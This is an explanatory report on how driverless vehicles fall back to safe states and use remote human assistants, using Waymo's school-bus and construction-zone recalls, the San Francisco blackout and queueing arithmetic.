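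A railway crossing is an even worse place to stop, because a freight train can need a mile or more to brake. The planning software should hold the car before the tracks until there is room on the far side, and if a fallback begins on the crossing, it should normally move the car off it. Engineers can mark crossings and fire-station exits on the map as places to avoid, but the car must also handle temporary hazards, such as a hose across the road.

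The term "minimal risk condition" obscures these differences. Koopman points out that the definition from SAE, the engineering body behind the standard terms for automated driving, requires a stable stop that reduces crash risk, but not the lowest possible risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout, legal scholar Smith argues that, at a minimum, a vehicle should not be considered to have reached a minimal risk condition if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

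Smith's comparison with a human driver is useful because it allows for a car that cannot move, just as a driver whose steering has failed may have to stop in a live lane. The comparison would not allow for a working car that stops there merely because its software cannot determine what to do.

A draft UN text replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The new name is more accurate, but it does not specify where a car may stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the proposed UN reporting rules would not require a report when a vehicle reaches this condition in an unsafe place, and do not define "unsafe place". Under these rules, a car that stopped in the middle of a ring road might count as having completed its fallback successfully.

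### Safe states for trains, ships and aircraft

The right fallback depends on how the vehicle moves and what the traffic around it will do.

| Vehicle | Usual safe state | When that state can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped away from moving traffic | Near floodwater, or if someone is trapped underneath |
| Train | Stopped on the track with signals protecting it | In a burning tunnel, or if passengers walk onto the line |
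| Ship | Holding position or anchored in clear water | In a busy channel, or if wind and current push it towards rocks |
| Aircraft in flight | Flying at a safe height, then landing | If fuel is low or the controls are failing |

Stopping is simplest for trains. Railway signals keep following trains out of an occupied section of track, and engineers design the brakes to apply automatically if they lose air pressure or a control signal. An onboard obstacle detector can therefore trigger braking right away, since the train doesn't need a place to pull over. But a train may need more distance to stop than its cameras can cover, and a driverless metro train with a fire on board should usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get out.

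A large tanker can take several kilometres to stop. If the crew or software shuts down a ship's engine, the ship drifts with the wind and current. A safer fallback may be to slow down, keep steering and head for open water. Near the shore, an anchor can hold the ship if the water is shallow enough and the seabed is suitable. A fallback that is sensible at one point in a voyage can cause a grounding an hour later, so the software has to keep updating its choice.

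An aircraft in flight must keep moving through the air to produce lift. If a camera-based landing system loses track of the runway, the aircraft can go around by stopping its descent and climbing away for another approach. The go-around needs attitude, speed and height data from a source other than the camera system, since the crew or autopilot cannot fly the climb from a faulty camera estimate.

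There is little time near the ground to decide whether to go around. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a standard three-degree path descends about 12 feet a second. From 200 feet, it would reach the runway in about 16 seconds, and it will keep sinking briefly after a go-around begins.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes a way to catch bad camera estimates during an approach. A network locates points on the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system then uses a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. If several points imply one position and another point disagrees by far more than its estimated uncertainty, the result is suspect. The check is less useful when the network misplaces all the points in the same way, for example by mistaking a parallel taxiway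 for the runway.

Small drones have more choices, because some can hover or land almost anywhere. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of a drone safety system that runs independently of the autopilot, assesses risk during the flight and carries out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and in a city the nearest open ground may be a road or a playground.

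## Asking a human who is somewhere else

If a driverless car's software can't determine how to continue after the car slows down or stops, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who may be thousands of miles away. The assistant usually answers a simple question from a single car within seconds. But in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco produced more questions than the staff could handle, and in January 2026 an assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

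### From the car's question to the human's answer

Suppose a Waymo taxi reaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car sends a request about which lane is closed, and software passes it to an available human assistant. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video to see what led up to the request.

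A remote assistant can confirm a fact, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The car's software checks the answer against its own sensor data and decides whether to follow it. If the car still cannot continue, Waymo may send a roadside crew to retrieve it.

The software keeps working on the problem while it waits. A van blocking the lane, for example, may drive away before the assistant replies. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

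### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls the steering and brakes over a data link. A remote driver needs very recent video because a car at 40 mph travels about 18 feet during a 300-millisecond delay. A remote assistant can tolerate more delay because the car does its own steering and braking.

In early 2026, seven companies described how they use remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not let its remote staff steer, brake or accelerate, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also limit their remote staff to giving advice.

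Tesla said in its letter that its staff can go further and take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

All seven companies say their cars can reject bad advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride across it. Rejecting bad advice is easy when the car can detect the danger itself, but much harder when it requested help because its software could not interpret the scene.

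Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Advice is less sensitive to delay than steering is, as the companies say, but a wrong answer can be as dangerous as a steering error. If a car has stopped until an assistant confirms whether a light is red, the answer may decide whether it moves.

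The letters also describe what happens when help does not come. For example, Aurora's lorries would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars should look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Most of these plans deal with a lost connection and give less detail on what happens when the connection works but nobody is free to answer.

### Four conditions for remote assistance to work

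Koopman lists four things that have to go right:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request. A person lying in the road may have tripped or been hit, and the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough authority over the car, to solve the problem. Company policy may forbid moving the car remotely, for example.
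4. The answer has to be right, because the car often has no way to detect a mistake.

Remote help can fail in different ways. In the San Antonio flood, the car kept going without waiting for advice. In the Cruise crash, the car had started to drag the woman before remote staff could step in.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

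According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles passed the bus after the taxi stopped. The taxi then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant replied "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

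The taxi met Koopman's first condition, and because it was stopped, there was time to look carefully. The fourth condition was not met. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No" or what the video showed, so the second may not have been met either.

The taxi was doing the right thing before it asked for help, and the human's answer made it less safe. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that it was recalling its software over school buses, but better software would not necessarily have stopped the car from accepting a wrong answer.

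One "No" may not be enough. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time (both figures are invented). In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly say "No" in 9 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants correctly say "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, and a car that moved off after every "No" would pass the bus illegally in one of every 12 such cases.

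If a second assistant also had to say "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the signals would still be active in only about one case in 1,090. The real gain would be smaller, because the mistakes of two people watching the same unclear video would not be fully independent. Operators could still ask for a second answer only when the advice would make the car less cautious, and immediately accept advice to stay put. This would take little staff time if such conflicts are rare.

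### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had added this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

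The backlog grew as the outage continued. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that its cars coped with the early stages, then sent more and more requests as evening came, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo did not suspend the service immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

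At 5:46 p.m., San Francisco mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at about 6 p.m., but the texts suggest it did not tell the mayor right away, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City staff called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At least three cars hindered emergency crews, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

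Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections while they waited for human commands. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The CBS figure is therefore probably a count of retrievals, which would leave out cars that blocked an intersection for several minutes and then drove on. About 96% of the long stops ended without a retrieval.

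### Was it a backlog or a lost connection?

Some news outlets blame the phone network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G service failed. Smith, writing before Waymo gave its explanation, suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected all the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly.

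Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better than a complete loss of connection does. If no requests had reached the staff, they would have had no backlog. The long wait on the emergency hotline also suggests the staff were overloaded. And Waymo designs its cars to find somewhere to pull over when they lose contact, but many of these cars stood in intersections as if waiting for a reply.

Both problems may have occurred together. A weak signal in some streets would have made the video poorer and each request slower to answer, lengthening the queue for every other car. Waymo has not published the response times or connection records needed to determine what happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to give the state regulator the number of stalled cars.

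### How a queue of cars builds up

A small increase in requests for help can make cars wait much longer. Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 remote assistants, each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, and a car stands still until it gets an answer. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty, but the other figures are invented because no operator publishes how often its cars ask for help.

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. Each answer takes an assistant half a minute, so a car sends a request every 20.5 minutes, and the fleet of 1,000 sends about 49 a minute. That keeps about 24 assistants busy and leaves the other 46 free, so a car hardly ever has to wait.

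Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each car sends a request for every 5 minutes of driving. If an assistant started on every request immediately, each car would send one every 5.5 minutes and the fleet would send about 182 a minute, enough to occupy 91 assistants. But 70 assistants can answer only 140 requests a minute, so a queue forms.

The queue stops growing once enough cars have stopped that the rest send only 140 requests a minute. A moving car sends one request every five minutes on average, so this happens when 700 cars are moving and 300 are stopped. Of the stopped cars, 70 are getting an answer and 230 are waiting for one. The average wait is 230 ÷ 140, or about 1.6 minutes, which makes the whole stop a little over two minutes. The queue would come close to its full length within about 15 minutes.

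| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Assistants busy | Cars waiting | All cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 49 | 24 | About 0 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 48 | About 0 | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 140 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 3 minutes | 140 | 70 | 510 | 580 |

The assistants reach their limit when each car asks about once every 6.6 minutes of driving. Doubling the usual number of questions does almost no harm, but doubling it again leaves nearly a third of the fleet stopped. Smooth service through several small power cuts could therefore give an operator little warning of what a large one would do.

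The time each answer takes matters just as much. If a confusing scene or a poor connection raised it from 30 to 45 seconds, the 5-minute case would leave 533 cars standing instead of 300. If better tools cut it to 20 seconds, about 63 assistants could handle all the requests without a lasting queue.

Answering the most urgent requests first would also help. With 70 assistants each taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. A car blocking an ambulance could reach an assistant almost at once, even with 230 others waiting, if the operator's software identified it as urgent and moved it to the front of the queue.

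The example is simpler than a real fleet. Cars often resolve a request without help, which shortens the queue. But Waymo's 70 assistants served all its cities, and each could answer only the types of request they had trained for. Stopped cars can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout, so answering the second car in a line may not help until the first one moves.

### From the blackout to July 4

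Waymo's representative told the March hearing that, after the blackout, the company gave its cars information about power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents. It also gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking problems by urgency. In the queue example, these changes would mean fewer questions, more people to answer them and a better order for doing so.

Outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements are. Waymo's representative could not say how many staff the company had added for surges, and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argues that the incident exposed the limits of remote supervision when people need a car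 moved urgently.

San Francisco had another large traffic jam on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came for the fireworks. Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of battery and needed towing. ABC7's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports about a dozen.

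At one junction, a line of robotaxis stood behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers further back gradually realised the cars were not moving and overtook them one by one. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also blamed unplanned road closures in a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

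Waymo did not mention a backlog of requests this time, so the July jam does not show that its changes after the blackout failed. The jam did expose a limit of remote help, because remote staff cannot recharge a flat battery. The line behind the disabled car is more troubling, because remote assistants are there to solve problems like finding a way round a blocked lane. It is unclear from these reports whether the cars asked for help.

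The mayor then wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for tougher rules. The letter cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" (ABC7, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). These overrides are presumably the controls that let police and firefighters move a car themselves. If so, a second backup failed when the first was of little use. Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

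### The Senate inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on the seven companies' letters and follow-up answers. Every company refused to say how often its cars request help. Waymo told the senator that the number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because they resolve most requests before anyone answers, and that publishing it would help competitors.

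The refusal leaves a serious gap because, as the queue example shows, an outsider needs the request rate and the handling time to work out whether 70 assistants are enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars in February, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. At the same ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 assistants. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car because its software requests help less often per mile than before, but it has not published the figures.

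The inquiry also asked about connection delay. These are the one-way figures in the Senate report:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | Not stated |
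| Zoox | Not stated | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Senate report calls this an unnecessary risk and points out that Waymo's overseas connection is two-thirds slower than its domestic one.

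The extra 0.2 seconds in the round trip matters little for advice to a stationary car, because the assistant may need 30 seconds to understand the scene. The case for requiring American licences is stronger, because traffic rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules. Neither an overseas location nor a short delay explains the wrong answer in Austin, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus's stop arms stayed out the whole time.

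The Senate report is more persuasive when it cites the Austin incident to counter the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he plans legislation on where remote staff are located, their qualifications, connection delay and reporting.

### Should cars ask less, or should operators hire more people?

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should rely less on humans. He says the December jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to cross dark intersections without the extra check. In the queue example, halving the number of questions helps more than adding 20 assistants, and it costs nothing in wages.

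The 7,000 crossings only partly support this view. Waymo says its cars made them without incident, but a human had confirmed an unknown number. Even if the cars had made all 7,000 alone, the rule of three would show only that the incident rate was below about one in 2,300 crossings. At that rate, a fleet that makes thousands of crossings in one evening could still have several crashes. Waymo needs to know how often its assistants corrected the car at a dark signal, because if they almost never did, the check mostly caused delay.

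Koopman disagrees and argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants. Companies, in Koopman's view, should treat the assistants' work as safety-critical and have enough of them to handle a sudden surge in demand. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, also wants Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the blackout shows a need to regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

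The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are thinking of different requests for help. A dark traffic light is a common problem with a known rule, so a well-tested car should seldom need help with it. A person lying in the road or a police officer giving unusual signals may need human judgement, and cutting routine requests would free more staff for those cases. But software that requests help less often may also stop requesting it when it is confidently wrong, so an operator should cut one type of request at a time and check the results.

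Extra staff would not help if an earthquake knocked out the phone network as well as the power. Every car would have to move out of the way without advice. In December, cars stood in San Francisco's intersections even though they faced a much easier version of that task.

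## Repairing a fleet and finding out whether the repair worked

When a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake, its operator has to change the software or keep the cars away from the situation that caused it. The change can reach thousands of cars within days, but finding out whether it worked takes much longer. Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses, and in June 2026 to keep them out of freeway construction zones. After each update, cars made similar mistakes again.

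### From one event to a fleet-wide update

An operator's repair work usually goes through these steps:

1. Notice the event, through the fleet's own monitoring or a report from outside.
2. Find similar events in the fleet's logs, to learn how often the mistake happens and when it began.
3. Restrict the service if somebody could get hurt before the repair is ready.
4. Find the cause.
5. Change the software, the training data or the map.
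6. Validate the change by replaying recorded events and running simulations and track tests.
7. Release it to a few cars first, then to the rest.
8. Watch for the old mistake and for new ones.

Similar events are hard to find when the search depends on what the software recognised. If engineers search for every time a car moved while its software registered a school bus's extended stop arm, they will miss the times when the software did not recognise the arm at all. A search for every large vehicle standing at a known bus stop would find more of these, but people would have to sort through many harmless results.

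Engineers also must decide which events to work on first, and the injuries so far are a poor guide. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating, partly to determine how the cars should behave near schools at drop-off time. If Waymo is right, the car did better than an attentive driver would have, even though a child was hurt. Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, but it is a driving error that could kill someone.

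A better way to rank events is to multiply how often each one happens by the harm expected each time. Suppose cars scrape gates ten times a month and never injure anyone, and enter active roadworks twice a month with a 1% chance of killing a worker each time. The roadworks would then cause a death about every four years, so they should rank first even though the gates produce all the damage reports.

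A staged release limits the harm from a bad update and works best when the new fault is common. Suppose each car drives 1,000 miles a week and the operator updates 200 of its 4,000 cars. If the new version makes a serious mistake every 20,000 miles, those 200 cars will make about ten in the first week, and the operator can stop the release. If the mistake happens once in a million miles, the first week has an 82% chance of passing without one. The operator may then update the rest of the fleet, which will make the mistake about four times a week.

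### The school-bus fault and the first repair

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses, which helps when a city bus is trying to pull out. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

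The existing feature caused this behaviour only when combined with the new prediction method. Engineers who tested the predictions alone might have measured an improvement. To find the fault, they would have had to test the whole system around stopped school buses.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo traced the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past. The company's own monitoring found the event, and nobody had issued a citation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus on the same day, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. These may be two separate events, since one car slowed and the other stopped.

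NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report of the Atlanta event. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency reasoned that they had probably done the same thing before. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On October 30, the company decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. It updated the cars in stages from November 5 to November 17, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus.

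The last car received the hotfix 56 days after the first known event. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and said that no collisions had occurred.

Waymo decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 driving systems, two weeks after updating the last car. A company must notify NHTSA of a safety defect even after repairing it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. NHTSA received Waymo's report on December 8, according to the recall record, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), though the published filing has a submission date of December 10. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* dates the notice November 8, which must be wrong because Waymo had not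 yet decided on a recall.

### More school buses in Austin

By December 5, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 times that Waymo cars illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brings the total to 24. The NTSB also mentions one on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. In Atlanta, the count rose from six in early December to nine by late January.

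The Austin district told NHTSA of five incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. These are hard to interpret because Waymo was updating its cars in stages, so a car that passed a bus on November 10 could have been running the old or the new software. Judging the repair requires knowing which one each car was running. The December and January incidents are clearer because Waymo had updated every car by then.

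The district's counts do not show the "material improvement" that Waymo reported at the time. The district recorded 20 violations in about 15 weeks of school before December 6, or 1.3 a week. In the next three and a half weeks of school, excluding the winter holidays, it recorded five, or 1.4 a week. Five incidents are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true figure could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.3 a week.

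The cars were probably passing buses for more than one reason. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's first reports to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. In the January 12 incident, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off. The hotfix could have worked as Waymo intended without fixing these other causes.

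Waymo said it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which engineers could use to train the software. Koopman cites a March 2026 *WIRED* article about this effort as an example of training that failed to fix an edge case. More pictures of flashing lights can help software recognise them, but they do little if the software already recognises the lights and then gives another rule priority. The data were still worth collecting, because the car's query to the assistant on January 12 suggests that the software had low confidence about whether the signals were on. Waymo was still reviewing the results in mid-January, so the incidents up to then do not show how well retraining worked.

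The district also asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when school buses were running. Waymo refused, saying its fixes were sufficient and its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. A pause during those hours would have prevented the January 12 incident, which happened just before 8 a.m., and given the company time to check the repair with human drivers on board.

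Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, made a different comparison with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations, and about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not get a second one. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets many more buses than one driver does. But all the cars get the same software, so one citation should lead to a fix for the whole fleet. Violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure. Waymo's safety chief said its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but that figure is too vague to calculate a rate for Austin.

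On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy in Waymo's school bus recall was adequate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists it as RQ26006. Some reports date it to November 9, when the agency announced it. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives this as the number of cars Waymo updated in 2025, but Waymo's filing gives 3,067. The lower figure may leave out cars that Waymo has since retired.

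Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if many incidents happened in the months just after the update and few or none happened after that.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. This table combines dates from the company's filings with later accounts.

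| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| April 20 | Waymo starts reviewing the entries, then restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
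| June 16 | Cars start to receive new software |
| June 25 | Cars start to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more entries |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes |

In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo gave two possible causes for the spring entries into construction zones. The software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Either cause could explain the ride of one passenger, Elliot Slade, who saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance and then felt the car speed up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

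Waymo did not trace the fault to a single release. The recalled software goes back to March 2022, so engineers had no earlier fault-free version to restore. In the school bus case, however, they could compare the cars' behaviour before and after a particular change.

Waymo's first repair, in April, gave the cars better information about freeway closures and improved how they responded to it. This should help when a closure is on a published schedule, but it offers less protection when a road crew starts early, moves its cones or closes a different lane. Four weeks after the last Phoenix entries, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area.

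The June software was a more thorough repair. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

The published documents seem to disagree about when the remedy was ready. The first public version of Waymo's filing with NHTSA, dated June 17, includes no finished remedy, but the revised version of July 2 gives June 16 as the date cars began receiving the new software. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) explains the difference: it dates Waymo's original report to June 12, four days before the cars began receiving the software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July, but Waymo's revised filing gives June 25.

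### The return of the fault and the California ban

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

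Waymo responded more slowly than it had in May, when it restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries. In November, its cars were still on freeways four days after the Burlingame entries, and three more drove into closed lanes that day.

California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. It noted that the latest incidents had come after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger trips, and will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities, and said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

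The second closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to Rivers. The Machine Record notes a press report that gives 3,871. The June recall covered the same number, so the reporter may have copied it from there. Waymo has not finished the new remedy, and until it does, the pause in freeway driving keeps the cars away from the hazard.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall for the way its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on May 8, 2026, in which an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car responded as if the officer's instruction had ended when the officer disappeared from view.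 Losing track of a person also contributed to the Uber and Cruise crashes.

Waymo began sending out a repair in mid-September and finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall came more than six months after the crash, partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless cars should handle officers' signals. The cars received this repair before the public recall, but Waymo issued the closed-lane recall before it had a software repair. A recall date therefore gives little indication of how long a fleet drove with a fault.

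### How little a quiet month proves

After an update, an operator usually watches to see whether the mistake happens again. If a mistake happens *r* times a month on average, and the events are independent, the chance of none in *t* months is e⁻ʳᵗ. The table shows the chance of a month without the mistake if the repair did nothing, and how long the operator would have to go without seeing it for that chance to fall to 5%.

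| Mistakes per month before the repair | Chance of a quiet month if nothing is fixed | Quiet months needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 12 |

The rarer a mistake is, the longer an operator must wait to find out whether a repair worked. If a mistake happened four times a month before the repair, one month without it is good evidence that something has improved. If it happened only once every two months, a month without it is the most likely result even if the engineers changed nothing, and the operator needs six such months to have good evidence.

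Even the first row shows only that the repair had some effect. By the rule of three, a month without mistakes is compatible with a true rate of up to three a month, so the repair may have removed only a quarter of the mistakes. To show that the rate has fallen by 90%, from 4 a month to 0.4, the operator would need seven and a half months without a mistake.

Waymo's staged release of the school-bus hotfix could not provide much evidence either. The 12 citations came over 51 days. If the number of updated cars rose steadily over the 12-day release, they drove about as much as the whole fleet would in six days. If the hotfix had done nothing, Waymo would have expected 1.4 citations for updated cars during the release, with a 24% chance of none.

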